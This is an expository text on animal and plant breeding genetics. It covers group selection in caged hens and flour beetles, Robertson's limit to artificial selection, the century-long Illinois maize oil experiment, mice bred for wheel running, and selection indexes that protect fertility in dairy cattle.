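Choosing whole cages avoids this problem, because the harm a bully does lowers her cage's average. William Muir, an animal geneticist at Purdue University, began testing this method on White Leghorn hens in 1982. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (1996) describes how he housed the daughters of each rooster together in a cage and kept or rejected them as a group. He also kept an unselected control line, with one hen to a cage.

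In the second generation, 68% of the selected line's hens died within a year. By the sixth, 8.8% did, about the same as among the control hens that lived alone. Most of this improvement came by the third generation. Over the whole period, yearly egg production rose from 91 to 237 eggs per hen originally housed.

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. Average survival over the year rose from 169 to 348 days, which would have roughly doubled the egg count by itself. Hens also laid on 68% of the days they were alive instead of 52%, which alone would have raised the count by about 31%. Muir had therefore mainly improved survival, which a breeder can easily miss by looking only at how often each surviving hen lays.

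The control hens lived alone, however, so they can't be used to estimate how mortality in shared cages would have changed without selection. Better lighting or management might have reduced pecking over the years, so selection may not have caused the entire fall in mortality.

The biologist David Sloan Wilson tells a more dramatic version of the experiment in an essay for Prosocial World, in which Muir compared two breeding methods. Breeding from the best hen in each cage produced "a nation of psychopaths" whose egg production fell, while breeding from the best cages raised production by 160% in six generations. The 160% matches the rise from 91 to 237 eggs that Muir reported. But Muir's paper compares the selected line with an unselected control, not with a line bred from the best hen in each cage.

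Craig and Muir's companion paper, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (1996), compared the selected hens with the controls and with a commercial strain, in single cages and in cages of twelve. The commercial strain had its own ancestry and breeding history, so even a large difference between it and Muir's hens couldn't show what selecting individuals would have done to Muir's original stock. These experiments demonstrate only the benefit of selecting groups, although Wilson's explanation of how selecting individuals can backfire is sound in theory.

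### When selection moves the average backwards

The breeder's equation can include indirect effects. A hen's egg number is then

egg number = flock average + her own direct effect + her cage-mates' indirect effects + environment

If a breeder chooses individual hens from cages of *n* unrelated birds, the expected change in the flock's average is

response = i × [V_D + (n − 1) × C] ÷ σ_P

V_D is the variance of the direct effects, and C is the covariance between a hen's direct effect on herself and her indirect effect on each companion. As before, i is the selection intensity and σ_P is the phenotypic standard deviation. If C is zero, the formula is the ordinary breeder's equation. If productive hens tend to harm their companions, C is negative, and the formula multiplies it by the number of companions.

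Suppose V_D is 100, C is −40 and σ_P is 20, with four hens to a cage. A breeder who keeps the best fifth, so that i is 1.4, and ignores indirect effects will expect a gain of 1.4 × 100 ÷ 20 = 7 eggs. The actual response is

1.4 × (100 − 3 × 40) ÷ 20 = −1.4

The flock loses 1.4 eggs per hen in a generation. With two hens to a cage, the expression in brackets would be 100 − 40 = 60, and selection would work. A breeding programme that works in small cages can therefore fail in larger ones even if the hens' alleles are the same, although each bully may do less harm to each companion in a bigger group.

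The variance of the indirect effects also matters. If it is 25 in this flock, and the environment contributes the rest of the variance in egg number, the expected changes per generation are as follows:

| What the breeder chooses | Cage-mates unrelated | Cage-mates half-sisters |
|---|---|---|
| Best individual hens | −1.4 eggs | +0.5 eggs |
| Best whole cages | +3.4 eggs | +5.4 eggs |

Housing relatives together helps with both methods. A bully caged with her half-sisters mostly harms birds likely to carry the same alleles, so those alleles lower the records of other bullies too. Caging half-sisters together also increases the genetic differences between cages, which gives a breeder who selects whole cages more variation to choose from. Muir housed sisters together and judged them as a group, so his design had two advantages.

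Selecting whole cages ignores useful differences between the hens within a cage. If the hens in this example had no effect on one another, choosing the best individuals would add 7.8 eggs per generation, while choosing the best cages of half-sisters would add 6.1. These figures assume that the breeder selects equally strictly either way, but strict selection is harder with cages because there are fewer of them. Group selection is therefore better only if hens affect their cage-mates enough to outweigh these disadvantages.

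### Beetles selected as whole populations

Evolutionary biologists had argued about group selection long before Muir's experiment, mostly in connection with wild animals. In an essay on that dispute, Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, recounts that before 1966 several biologists believed predators limit their own breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. The difficulty is that a fox with fewer cubs leaves more rabbits for all the foxes nearby, including those that breed as fast as they can. Restraint can spread only if

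C ÷ B < F_ST

Here C is the reduction in a fox's offspring from restraint (not the covariance in the hen formula), B is the increase in its neighbours' offspring, and F_ST measures how closely related neighbours are. If a fox loses 5% of its offspring through restraint and its neighbours have 20% more, F_ST has to be above 0.25, which is high for animals that move around and mix.

Yudkowsky describes a simulation in which altruists gave up 3% of their fitness and all-altruist groups did twice as well as all-selfish ones. Both types survived when each group had 25 animals, but the selfish type took over completely when each had 50. Selection between groups can therefore preserve altruism, but in this simulation it failed in moderately sized groups despite the large benefit to the group.

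A breeder can make selection between groups much stronger than it usually is in nature. In 1976 the biologist Michael Wade reported doing this with the red flour beetle, *Tribolium castaneum*. He founded each population with 16 adults and counted the adults 37 days later. In one treatment he used the largest populations to found the next set, and in another he used the smallest. In a control series, every population founded one successor, so selection could act within populations but not between them.

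The selected populations responded within three or four rounds, and at times they differed from the controls by more than 200%. The controls also shrank over nine rounds, from an average of over 200 adults to nearly 50, which Wade attributed to selection within the populations. A beetle that eats eggs gains food and removes competitors, so cannibalism can spread even though it makes the population smaller.

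Inbreeding may also have contributed to this decline. With 16 founders in every round, the inbreeding coefficient would rise by about 3% per round and reach roughly 25% after nine, as high as in the offspring of full siblings. Inbreeding depression could have reduced the number of surviving young. But the populations that Wade selected for large size also started from 16 beetles each round, and they did much better, so selecting whole populations clearly had an effect.

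### What changed in the beetles

In Yudkowsky's retelling, Wade selected for small populations of beetles, and the adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae", instead of restraining their breeding. Yudkowsky uses this as a warning against expecting natural selection to produce outcomes people find attractive. Selecting for a low adult count favors anything that keeps the number of adults down, and eating the young does so while also feeding the cannibal.

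Wade's findings support part of this account. He tested the beetles to find the individual characteristics behind the differences in population size, and took this work further in a 1979 follow-up. He concluded that changes in cannibalism were partly responsible, but he also listed changes in fecundity (the number of eggs that females lay), development time and body weight. If changes in fecundity helped to explain the difference in numbers, females from the small populations must have laid fewer eggs than those from the large ones.

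Reduced breeding was therefore part of the response, alongside cannibalism. A female may lay fewer eggs because she is unhealthy or more affected by crowding, so the reduction doesn't mean that the beetles were holding back for the good of the group. Still, the contrast between cannibalism and reduced breeding is sharper in the essay than in Wade's results. The summary of his 1976 paper also doesn't mention a preference for eating females.

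The retelling leaves out the populations that Wade selected for large size, which are at least as relevant to the dispute over group selection. Selection within the populations was reducing their size, so choosing the smallest populations reinforced its effect. Choosing the largest ones opposed it and still produced a large response. If reduced cannibalism contributed to that response, group selection favoured beetles that ate fewer of one another's young, which is closer to what the early group selectionists had hoped to find. But Wade decided which populations reproduced, and wild populations rarely face such strict selection.

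Research on a related species makes it more plausible that selection could change cannibalism quickly. *Physiological Bases of Genetic Differences in Cannibalism Behavior* (Giray, Luyten and colleagues, 2001) studied two strains of the confused flour beetle, *Tribolium confusum*. Inbreeding had produced one strain with a high rate of cannibalism and one with a low rate, and the difference had lasted for over two decades without selection.

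In good conditions, beetles of the low-cannibalism strain survived well whether or not they ate eggs. Beetles of the high-cannibalism strain survived as well only if they had eggs to eat. They also had a bigger appetite for eggs but were no better at searching for them. Giray and colleagues suggest that eating eggs compensates these beetles for being poorly adapted to their ordinary food. A breeder who selected for low numbers could therefore end up with beetles that are both more cannibalistic and worse at living on flour.

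### Do these effects matter on ordinary farms?

Muir's hens lived in conditions that made them more likely to harm each other. They shared a cage they couldn't leave, and in Craig and Muir's comparison their beaks were intact, whereas many farmers trim beaks to prevent injuries. Sceptics point out that most breeders ignore indirect genetic effects and still get higher yields year after year. If these effects often reversed the response to selection, breeders would have noticed.

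This is a good argument against expecting frequent reversals. According to the formula, selecting individuals lowers the average only if the total harm to companions outweighs the direct benefit. In dairy cows with plenty of feed, one cow's milk yield probably has little effect on another's, so C should be close to zero. Wheat breeders usually compare plots that each contain a single variety, so they already select groups. A wheat plant that shades its neighbours gains little in such a trial, because the neighbours are the same variety.

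But steady gains don't show that indirect effects are absent. In the hen example, if C were −20 instead of −40, the expression in brackets would be 40, and egg number would rise by about 2.8 per generation. The breeder would see reliable progress without realising that the direct effects alone would add 7 eggs per generation.

Estimates from pigs suggest that indirect effects can be important outside hen cages. In 2008 Rob Bergsma and colleagues analysed records of 14,032 pigs and tried to separate each pig's effect on its own growth from its effect on its pen-mates' growth. When they counted both, the heritable variance in growth rate equalled 71% of the phenotypic variance, well above the usual heritability of growth. For feed intake, the figure was 70%. They found no heritable indirect effects on back fat thickness or muscle depth.

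A breeder may therefore need to account for pen-mates when selecting for growth but not when selecting for leanness. The large figures for growth are uncertain because pigs in the same pen also share a feeder, air and infections, whose effects can be hard to separate statistically from those of pen-mates' genes. Whether selecting the fastest-growing pigs makes the others grow more slowly depends on the covariance, so a large total variance doesn't show that it does.

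Selection experiments can test whether the estimated effects are real. In 2015 Irene Camerlink and colleagues reported on 480 pigs whose parents they had selected for good or bad estimated effects on their pen-mates' growth. After one generation, the pigs with better estimated effects did 40% less aggressive biting and 27% less ear biting. The estimates came from growth records, so selection reduced biting even though the researchers hadn't measured it in the parents. Straw bedding generally reduced harmful biting by much more than selection did.

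Companies that breed laying hens now test them in groups as well as alone. *Efficiency of genomic selection in an established commercial layer breeding program* includes mortality and feather condition in group cages among its traits. It lists smaller genetic gains for laying performance in group cages than in single cages. A company that recorded only hens living alone could therefore overestimate its progress in shared cages. WATTAgNet's *Genomic selection programs prepare today's layers for varied environments* reports that companies place groups of each rooster's daughters on different farms and in different types of housing. Survival responds most to this kind of selection, followed by egg production, which fits Muir's finding that most of his extra eggs came from hens that stayed alive.

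## Where selection stops and why repeated experiments diverge

Even breeders who measure exactly the trait they want can't expect the same gain in every generation. Falconer's large mice levelled off in size after 23 generations, while researchers in Illinois have raised the oil content of one line of maize for more than a century. Theory roughly predicts how far selection can go and how much two runs of the same experiment should differ, but the results of long experiments have often been far from those predictions.

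### Robertson's limit

In a closed population, genetic drift removes a fraction 1/(2Ne) of the additive genetic variance in each generation, where Ne is the effective population size. If Ne is 20, the loss is one fortieth. The response to a constant intensity of selection shrinks with the variance, so each response is 97.5% of the one before. If the first is 2 units, the total is

2 + 1.95 + 1.90 + … = 2 × 40 = 80 units

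or, in general,

total response = 2Ne × first generation's response

Alan Robertson published this limit in 1960. According to *Limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse*, he was confirming an earlier derivation by Dempster. In this example, the population makes half of its progress in the first 28 generations and has gained about 74 units after 100.

The formula works for a trait that depends on many genes of small effect, so drift removes most of the variation. If a few alleles have large effects, selection quickly makes them universal, and progress ends sooner than the formula predicts. The formula also leaves out new mutations, epistasis and any loss of fertility.

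*Models of long term artificial selection in finite population* describes a conflict that the limit creates for breeders. Choosing only a few extreme parents speeds up the early response but lowers Ne, which reduces the total response. Suppose a breeder measures 100 animals per generation for a trait with a heritability of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 4, and Ne equals the number of parents.

| Parents kept | Gain in first generation | Gain after 50 generations | Limit |
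|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.4 | 40 | 56 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 32 | 80 |

The breeder who keeps 50 parents doesn't catch up until about generation 105. With cattle that would take centuries, so a company competing for customers has little reason to wait.

### How far chance separates two lines

Robertson's limit is an average over many possible lines, so any single line will differ from it by chance. *Founder effect and response to artificial selection* divides this chance variation into the part due to the sampling of founders and the part due to the later sampling of parents.

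If drift is the main force acting on each locus, the variance among the averages of replicate lines is

variance among lines = 2F × initial additive genetic variance

where F is the inbreeding coefficient. As F approaches 1, the variance among lines approaches twice the initial additive variance. The doubling occurs because an ordinary animal's two alleles at a locus often differ, so that their effects partly cancel out. In a completely inbred line, every animal has two copies of the same allele, and nothing cancels.

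Suppose the trait in the 80-unit example has a heritability of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 5, which makes the additive variance 10. The final variance among lines is then 20, so their standard deviation is about 4.5 units. Most lines would end between 71 and 89 units above the start, so two runs would differ noticeably, but both would clearly have moved in the same direction.

Side effects are much less predictable than the change in the selected trait. For example, a second trait might have the same heritability and standard deviation as the selected trait, and a genetic correlation of 0.1 with it. After ten generations, the selected trait would have risen by an average of 18 units and the second by 1.8. Drift would make the change in each trait vary among lines, with a standard deviation of about 2.1 units. Nearly every line would improve in the selected trait, but in about one line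 in five the second trait would fall rather than rise as predicted.

### What a plateau can mean

The simplest cause of a plateau is that selection and drift have used up the additive variance. Every animal then has the same alleles at the loci that affect the trait, a state called fixation, and the breeder is choosing among differences that the animals can't pass on.

Progress can also stop while plenty of variation remains, because the most extreme animals breed poorly or die. Suppose one copy of an allele gives a fly extra bristles and two copies kill it. A breeder who wants bristly flies keeps only carriers. A quarter of their young die, and two thirds of the survivors are carriers. The breeder again keeps only the carriers, and the next generation has the same proportions, so the average number of bristles doesn't change.

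To distinguish these causes, a breeder can stop selecting and let the flies mate at random. The average should stay the same if the variation is exhausted, but fall back if natural selection has been opposing the breeder. In the bristle example, the proportion of carriers drops from 67% to 50% in one generation and to 15% after ten. Selecting in the opposite direction tests for remaining variation. The breeder could remove the harmful allele in a single generation by keeping only non-carriers, whereas a line without variation would not respond.

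Hill's *Estimation, effectiveness and opportunities of long term genetic improvement in animals* describes a fruit-fly experiment in which Yoo selected for bristle number for 80 generations. When Yoo stopped selecting, bristle number dropped sharply, because the line still carried both the alleles that raised it but reduced fitness and their alternatives. The line had not yet reached a plateau, so natural selection can work against a breeder well before progress stops. A drop like this does not by itself prove that natural selection was opposing the breeder, since recombination can also break up combinations of alleles that selection had brought together.

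Groen Kennisnet's *13.4 Selection limits* illustrates how natural selection can oppose breeders' selection with a line of chickens selected for low weight. The birds got steadily lighter for about 25 generations and then stopped, although breeders kept choosing the lightest. Hill mentions that some birds in the light lines of a broiler experiment had anorexia, and hens that hardly eat are unlikely to produce many chicks.

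Some plateaus have no agreed explanation. Winning times in the Kentucky Derby changed little between about 1950 and Hill's 2008 review, despite intense interest in breeding from fast horses. Greyhound times followed a similar pattern. Yet geneticists had estimated the heritability of racing performance at almost 50%, which should have allowed steady progress.

Hill doubts that thoroughbreds lack variation, because mutations should have supplied more over two centuries. He also notes that cheetahs run faster, so horses have not reached a general speed limit for mammals. He prefers the explanation that every new mutation affecting speed makes horses slower, but he calls this explanation weak. The heritability estimates might also be too high, because the sons of a famous stallion tend to get better trainers.

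### A century of selection in Illinois maize

In 1896 C. G. Hopkins at the University of Illinois began selecting maize for kernel composition. He started four lines from one variety, Burr's White, and selected one each for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein. Dudley (2007), in *From Means to QTL*, describes how researchers analysed individual ears each year and planted seed from about one in five, most recently 12 out of 60. By 2005 the high-oil line had gone through 106 generations of selection.

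| Line | Start | Around generation 100 |
|---|---|---|
| High oil | 4.7% oil | 22.4% |
| Low oil | 4.7% oil | close to 0% |
| High protein | 10.9% protein | 26.9% |
| Low protein | 10.9% protein | about 5% |

The low-oil and low-protein lines both stopped responding to selection by about generation 76. Oil can't fall below zero, and Hill suggests that 5% protein is near the minimum for a seed that can grow. Neither high line had reached a plateau.

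After 48 generations, researchers also began selecting part of each line in the opposite direction. Oil content fell in the reversed high-oil line, so the genetic variation was far from exhausted. Seven generations later, they switched part of that line back to selection for high oil, and its oil content rose again. Both lines were still responding to selection decades later.

The high-oil line has far exceeded Robertson's limit. By generation 70, the inbreeding coefficient was above 0.8 in all four lines, which implies that Ne averaged no more than about 22. Oil rose by 0.22 percentage points per generation at first, so the limit was at most 2 × 22 × 0.22, or about 10 points above the start. The line gained nearly 18 points by generation 100. By that generation, the rate should have dropped to about 0.02 points per generation, but it averaged 0.16 from generation 59 onwards. The early rate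 has a standard error of 0.07 points, but even a rate two standard errors higher would put the limit below the actual gain.

Falconer's forecast was also too low. In 1960, after reviewing experiments with mice and flies, he expected responses to last 20 to 30 generations and to separate high and low lines by 10 to 20 phenotypic standard deviations. At generation 61, the gap between the two oil lines was 34 times the original standard deviation.

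Short-term forecasts were much more accurate. In generation 65, geneticists estimated the genetic variance in each line and predicted the gain from one more round of selection. The predictions were similar to the average gain per generation up to then.

Gene mapping helps explain the large total. Researchers crossed the high-oil and low-oil lines, let the descendants interbreed for several generations, and compared 500 families using 479 DNA markers. They found just over 50 chromosome regions associated with oil content. A similar cross between the protein lines gave 41 to 50 regions for protein. These are probably minimums, because each cross used only five to seven plants from each line.

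Dudley and his colleagues had estimated from the response to selection that at least 69 loci separate the oil lines, and that the alleles for high oil had a frequency of only about 20% in Burr's White. If their effects were equal, the average plant would have had about 28 of 138 possible high-oil alleles, with a standard deviation of 4.7. A plant with all 138 would be more than 23 standard deviations above the average. No field of maize is large enough to contain one, but selection can produce one over many generations. Selection also makes rare alleles more common at first, which increases the variance, as in Reeve's simulations.

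This explanation fits the result, but researchers chose its numbers to make it fit. After 76 generations, they estimated that 54 loci affected oil content. As the line kept improving, they had to raise that estimate and lower the estimated starting frequency, so they could not have used the model to predict where selection would stop.

New mutations may also have contributed. In highly inbred mice, nearly all useful variation must come from new mutations, yet after 50 generations of selection the high and low lines differed by about 20% of the average weight. Hill estimates that mutation adds about 0.1% to heritability per generation. With an effective population size (Ne) of 22, this gain would balance the loss from drift at a heritability of about 4%. The realised heritability in the high-oil line was 8% in generations 59 to 88, so mutation might account for about half of the later progress.

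The environment affected the response to selection in the protein lines. When researchers began adding nitrogen fertiliser in generation 53, the high-protein line's response rose from 0.14 to 0.26 percentage points per generation. Dudley suggests that the extra nitrogen allowed alleles for high protein to show their effects. Anyone predicting the line's progress in 1896 would have had to foresee the change in fertiliser use as well as the genetics.

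Some side effects were easier to foresee. A kernel's components add up to 100%, so a higher share of protein or oil must mean a lower share of something else, which in both high lines was mostly starch. More than 80% of the regions that affected protein in the protein cross also affected starch. Other changes were less obvious. Protein rose from 10.9% to about 15% in both the high-oil and the low-oil line, which suggests a shared cause such as inbreeding or growing conditions, rather than selection for oil. Selection for low protein reduced oil from 4.7% to 3.1%, but selection for high protein left it unchanged.

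The experiment had only one line for each direction, so it can't show which of these changes would recur in a second run. Chance had some influence on the lines' genes. *Genes and genetics belong to maize haploid induction* cites one study in which drift could largely account for the differences between the oil lines at six marker loci, and another in which changes at 49 markers were consistent with selection.

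The closest thing to a repeat of the Illinois experiment was done in China. *Genetic dissection of QTLs for oil content in four maize DH populations* reports that breeders there raised oil content from 4.71% to 15.55% in 18 rounds of selection. The Illinois line took about 60 generations to reach that level. The Chinese breeders started from different stock, so the two programmes together show that selection can greatly increase oil content, but not that the time needed is predictable.

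### When the order of genetic changes matters

Epistasis, in which an allele's effect depends on alleles at other loci, may also prolong responses to selection. It can make replicate lines reach different endpoints even if they all start with the same alleles.

Suppose three loci affect the oil content of fully inbred maize plants. Alleles A and B each raise it, but they interfere with each other. Allele C works only if the plant has B and lacks A.

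| Alleles present | Oil content |
|---|---|
| None, or C alone | 10 |
| A, with or without C | 12 |
| B | 12 |
| A and B, with or without C | 11 |
| B and C | 15 |

If A happens to become fixed first, B lowers oil content and C does nothing, so the line stops at 12. If B becomes fixed first, C becomes useful and the line continues to 15. In the original plants, A and B looked equally good and C looked worthless, so a breeder who measured each allele's effect at the start could not have predicted that one line would gain more than twice as much as the other.

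Epistasis can also prolong a response. For example, an allele C can contribute almost nothing to the variance while another allele, B, is rare, but a lot once B is common. Eitan and Soller proposed this process for broilers. Dudley cites simulations in which epistasis mainly increased the number of generations with a steady response, without increasing the response per generation.

Crosses between the Illinois lines provide some evidence. If allelic effects simply add up, the offspring of two lines should have an oil content midway between their parents'. Offspring of the high-oil and low-oil lines had significantly less oil than that, possibly because alleles for low oil are dominant. But when researchers crossed the high-oil line with the reversed line that came from it, the offspring had significantly more oil than the midpoint.

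Dudley argues that epistasis can explain both results but dominance of low oil can't. The argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because alleles for low oil could be dominant at some loci and alleles for high oil at others. Different crosses would then give different results without any epistasis.

A cross between chickens selected for high weight and chickens selected for low weight gives more direct evidence. One locus had a large effect on weight in birds with one set of alleles at other loci, and no effect in birds with the alternative set. But Hill points out that hidden epistatic variation can't explain the response of inbred mice to selection, because they have almost no variation to release. Mutation and epistasis can also act together, since a new mutation may be useful only in combination with alleles that selection has already made common.

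### Four lines of running mice

The maize experiment lasted long enough to test forecasts of the limit, but it had no replicates. The wheel-running experiment in mice that Careau et al. studied has replicate lines. In 1993 researchers bought 224 mice and let them breed at random for two generations. They then founded eight lines of ten pairs each, four for selection and four as controls. *Can a Hybrid Line Break a Selection Limit on Behavioral Evolution* (Hiramatsu, Careau and Garland, 2024) describes the procedure. Each young adult gets a wheel for six days and is scored on the number of turns it runs on days five and six, when the wheel is no longer new. In the selected lines, the highest-scoring male and female from each family become parents, but they are never mated with each other.

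Running increased in all four selected lines. At the start, the mice averaged about 4,600 turns a day, or roughly 5 kilometres. The selected lines reached about 16,000 turns, or 18 kilometres, then levelled off between generations 17 and 25. They have since continued to run roughly two and a half to three times as far as the controls.

The plateau is far below Robertson's limit. With an Ne of about 35 and an average gain of about 500 turns per generation, the mice should eventually have gained about 35,000 turns, but they gained only about a third of that. By the same theory, they should still have had nearly three quarters of their additive variance at generation 22. Running distance was still heritable around that time, so the plateau did not begin because variation had run out.

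Natural selection doesn't seem to have been the cause either. *Selective Breeding for Voluntary Wheel-Running Behavior in Mice* reports no reduction in the selected lines' lifespan or lifetime reproductive success under long-term paired breeding.

Hiramatsu and colleagues think the cause is a trade-off between speed and time spent running. Distance is speed multiplied by time, so an allele that makes a mouse run 10% faster for 10% less time slightly reduces the distance. They estimated the genetic correlation between speed and time at 0.49 in the founding stock, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In one selected line, the correlation had become −0.86. Hazel's reasoning predicts such a shift, because selection first fixes the alleles that increase both speed and time.

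Researchers tried to get past the limit by crossing two of the selected lines and selecting the descendants for nine more generations. A cross can restore useful alleles that one line lost by chance, and a similar experiment had worked in mice selected for building large or small nests. At first the hybrids ran further than the average of the parent lines, mainly because they ran faster. That advantage then faded, and the hybrids never passed the old limit. The correlation between speed and time was still negative, at −0.58, which supports the trade-off explanation. But there was only one hybrid line, and the nest-building experiment had allowed three generations of random mating before selection resumed, which may have given recombination more time to produce useful combinations of alleles.

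The four selected lines run similar distances but combine speed and time differently. According to *Multiple solutions at the genomic level in response to selective breeding* (2023), every mouse in line 3 has two copies of a "mini-muscle" allele that halves the mass of the hindlimb muscles. Only some mice in line 6 have the allele, and none in lines 7 and 8 do.

Chance probably decided which lines kept the allele for small muscles. The allele had a frequency of about 7% in the founding stock, so a line with 20 founders had a 95% chance of starting with at least one copy. But its effect on muscle mass is recessive, and at 7% only about one mouse in 200 would have two copies, so selection had almost nothing to act on until drift made the allele more common. At generation 22, mice with small muscles did not run significantly further than others, and lines without the allele responded to selection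 just as well. If the researchers had kept only line 3, they might have concluded that breeding mice to run makes their leg muscles shrink.

Other side effects were consistent across the selected lines. Compared with the controls, these mice are smaller, have more endurance and a higher maximum oxygen consumption, and have larger hearts and brains. Endurance and oxygen supply contribute directly to running, so many different alleles that increase running would tend to improve them. A breeder can therefore predict a side effect more confidently when it helps to produce the selected trait than when it depends on a particular allele. Traits with no clear connection to running can diverge. For example, lines 7 and 8 differ in spleen mass and maze behaviour.

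The early rate of response is also fairly repeatable, though the fastest of Falconer's six lines of large mice gained almost twice as much per unit of selection as the slowest.

The genes behind the running are the least repeatable part of the experiment. *Large changes in detected selection signatures after a selection limit in mice* (Hillis, Yadgary and colleagues, 2024) compared the DNA of selected and control lines at generations 22 and 61. The two groups differed consistently in 258 regions at generation 22 but in only 11 at generation 61, and the most strongly differentiated regions hardly overlapped between the two generations. The researchers used different sequencing methods for each generation, but their simulations indicated that neither this nor drift was enough to explain the change. Allele frequencies at loci that affect running seem to have kept shifting for nearly 40 generations,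 while the distance the mice ran stayed about the same.

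## Selecting for several traits at once to prevent harm

A breeder who has measured a side effect can select against it. The simplest way is to set a minimum, for example by rejecting every cow below a certain level of fertility and choosing the best milkers from the rest. This wastes good animals, because it rejects a cow just below the minimum however much milk she gives. A selection index instead combines several traits into one weighted score, so a great strength can make up for a slight weakness. H. Fairfield Smith worked out the method for wheat in 1936, and L. N. Hazel adapted it for livestock in 1943.

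### Calculating the weights

The breeder first decides how much one more unit of each trait is worth if the other traits stay the same. These values can't serve directly as the weights in the score, because some traits are more heritable than others and selecting for one trait changes the others. The weights that give the largest expected gain in total value are

b = P⁻¹Ga

Here b lists the weights and a lists the values. P contains the phenotypic variances and covariances of the traits, and G contains their additive genetic variances and covariances. Multiplying by P⁻¹, the inverse of P, is the matrix equivalent of dividing by P.

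Take a herd in which milk yield has a phenotypic variance of 100 and fertility 25, with no phenotypic covariance between them. The additive genetic variances are 40 and 5, and the genetic covariance is −10. The farmer thinks a unit of fertility is worth three times as much as a unit of yield, so a = (1, 3). Multiplying G by a gives

yield: 40 × 1 − 10 × 3 = 10

fertility: −10 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 5

These numbers are the covariances between each measurement and a cow's total genetic value. Dividing each covariance by the phenotypic variance of its measurement gives the weights, 10 ÷ 100 = 0.1 for yield and 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2 for fertility. A cow 10 units above average in yield and 4 below in fertility scores 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. A cow 2 units above average in yield and 5 above in fertility scores 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, so the farmer prefers her.

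The standard deviation of the scores is √(0.1² × 100 + 0.2² × 25), or 1.41. For each unit of selection intensity, the two traits change by

yield: (40 × 0.1 − 10 × 0.2) ÷ 1.41 = 1.41

fertility: (−10 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.2) ÷ 1.41 = 0

Selecting on yield alone would raise yield by 4 and lower fertility by 1. A farmer who keeps fertility steady therefore gives up about 65% of the possible gain in yield. The index is still the better choice by the farmer's own values, because it adds 1.41 units of value, while selecting on yield alone adds only 4 − 3 = 1.

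The result depends heavily on the value the farmer puts on fertility:

| Value of a unit of fertility | Weights (yield, fertility) | Change in yield | Change in fertility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, −0.2 | +4.43 | −1.26 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0 | +4.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.2 | +1.41 | 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0.4 | −2.00 | +1.00 |

If fertility is worth 2, it gets no weight, and the farmer selects on yield alone. If it is worth 1, the weight is negative, so the farmer prefers the less fertile of two cows with equal yields. Her low fertility suggests that she carries alleles for high yield, and this outweighs the value of the lost fertility. An index maximises total value, so including a trait doesn't guarantee that it will stop declining. A breeder who wants to hold fertility steady, even if total value improves less, can use a restricted index, which adds that condition to the calculation. In this herd,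 a restricted index would give fertility twice the weight of yield.

### Fertility in dairy cows

Dairy breeding has been the largest test of the method. The first economic index from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), in 1971, included only milk and fat. Cows became steadily harder to get pregnant. Norman, Guinan and colleagues report in *Reproductive status of cows in Dairy Herd Improvement programs* that the time between calving and the next pregnancy grew by 37 days in American Holsteins from 1960 to 2000. They attribute 28 of those days, about 75%, to selection for yield.

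American breeders could select directly for fertility from 2003, when USDA added daughter pregnancy rate to its main index, Net Merit. Daughter pregnancy rate is the percentage of non-pregnant cows that become pregnant in each 21-day cycle, and one extra percentage point means about four fewer days until pregnancy. *Net merit as a measure of lifetime profit* (VanRaden and Seykora, 2003) put its genetic correlation with milk yield at −0.35. Yield therefore accounts for only about 12% (0.35²) of the genetic variance in fertility, so breeders can find many bulls that are good for both. In the imaginary herd the correlation is −0.71, so protecting fertility means giving up much more progress in milk yield.

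VanRaden and Seykora expected selection under the new index to raise pregnancy rate by 1 percentage point per decade, compared with no change under the previous index. But the index's correlation with protein yield fell from 0.81 to 0.74, and its correlation with milk yield fell from 0.68 to 0.58. If the index itself improved at the same rate as before, these figures imply about 9% less progress in protein and 15% less in milk.

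Other countries made different choices. In 2003 fertility had 1% of the weight in Germany's index and 13% in France's, and Sweden had been selecting for it since 1975. The American weights have also changed, as this selection from USDA (2025) shows:

| Year | Milk, fat and protein | Length of productive life | Fertility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 100% | – | – |
| 1994 | 74% | 20% | – |
| 2003 | 55% | 11% | 7% |
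| 2010 | 35% | 22% | 11% |
| 2025 | 39% | 12% | 6% |

Fertility probably had some protection before 2003. Farmers often cull cows that don't get pregnant, so selecting for a long productive life, which USDA included from 1994, also favours fertile cows. VanRaden and Seykora found that the genetic decline in Holstein fertility had stopped around 1995, although actual fertility kept falling because of changes in the cows' environment.

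Actual fertility has since improved. In Holsteins, the average interval between calvings fell from 409 days in 2010 to 397 in 2019, according to Norman and colleagues. The share of cows that conceived at the first insemination rose from 32% in 2010 to 38% in 2020. Farmers started inseminating 81 days after calving in both 2010 and 2019, so the shorter interval came from cows conceiving sooner once insemination began. Better breeding could explain this, but so could better management, such as hormone treatments that let farmers time inseminations more accurately.

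Jersey cows' calving interval rose from 388 days in 2013 to 400 in 2019 because farmers waited longer after calving before the first insemination. The wait grew from 74 days to 88, which accounts for the whole increase, and cows conceived sooner than before once insemination began. The longer interval had made Jersey fertility seem to be getting worse, as had a fall in the pregnancy rate that cows were expected to pass on. The Bullvine lists that fall as 0.99 points between Jerseys born in 2010 and those born in 2015, while Holsteins gained 0.24.

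Many farmers now deliberately delay the first insemination, but since 2003 the official model had assumed that every herd was ready to start 50 days after calving. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding (CDCB), which calculates the American evaluations, found that the old model had attributed some of the effects of these delays to the cows' genes. CDCB's *Daughter Pregnancy Rate (DPR)* (2026) explains that the genetic trend looked flat or even downward under the old model but rises for the same cows under the revised one, which estimates the waiting period for each herd and year.

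The revision took effect in August 2026 and raised the average pregnancy-rate value of Holstein bulls by 1.22 points, according to CDCB's *August 2026 Evaluation Recap* (2026). Breeding would have needed about 24 years to do the same at the rate VanRaden and Seykora forecast. The revision also changed how the bulls ranked for pregnancy rate, and CDCB's *Reintroducing Reproductive Performance Traits* (2026) gives correlations of 0.74 to 0.83 between the old and new rankings. Breeders had therefore been working with a misleading picture of fertility for years. Correcting it hardly altered which bulls the overall indexes favoured (the correlation was above 0.99), because fertility has so little weight in them.

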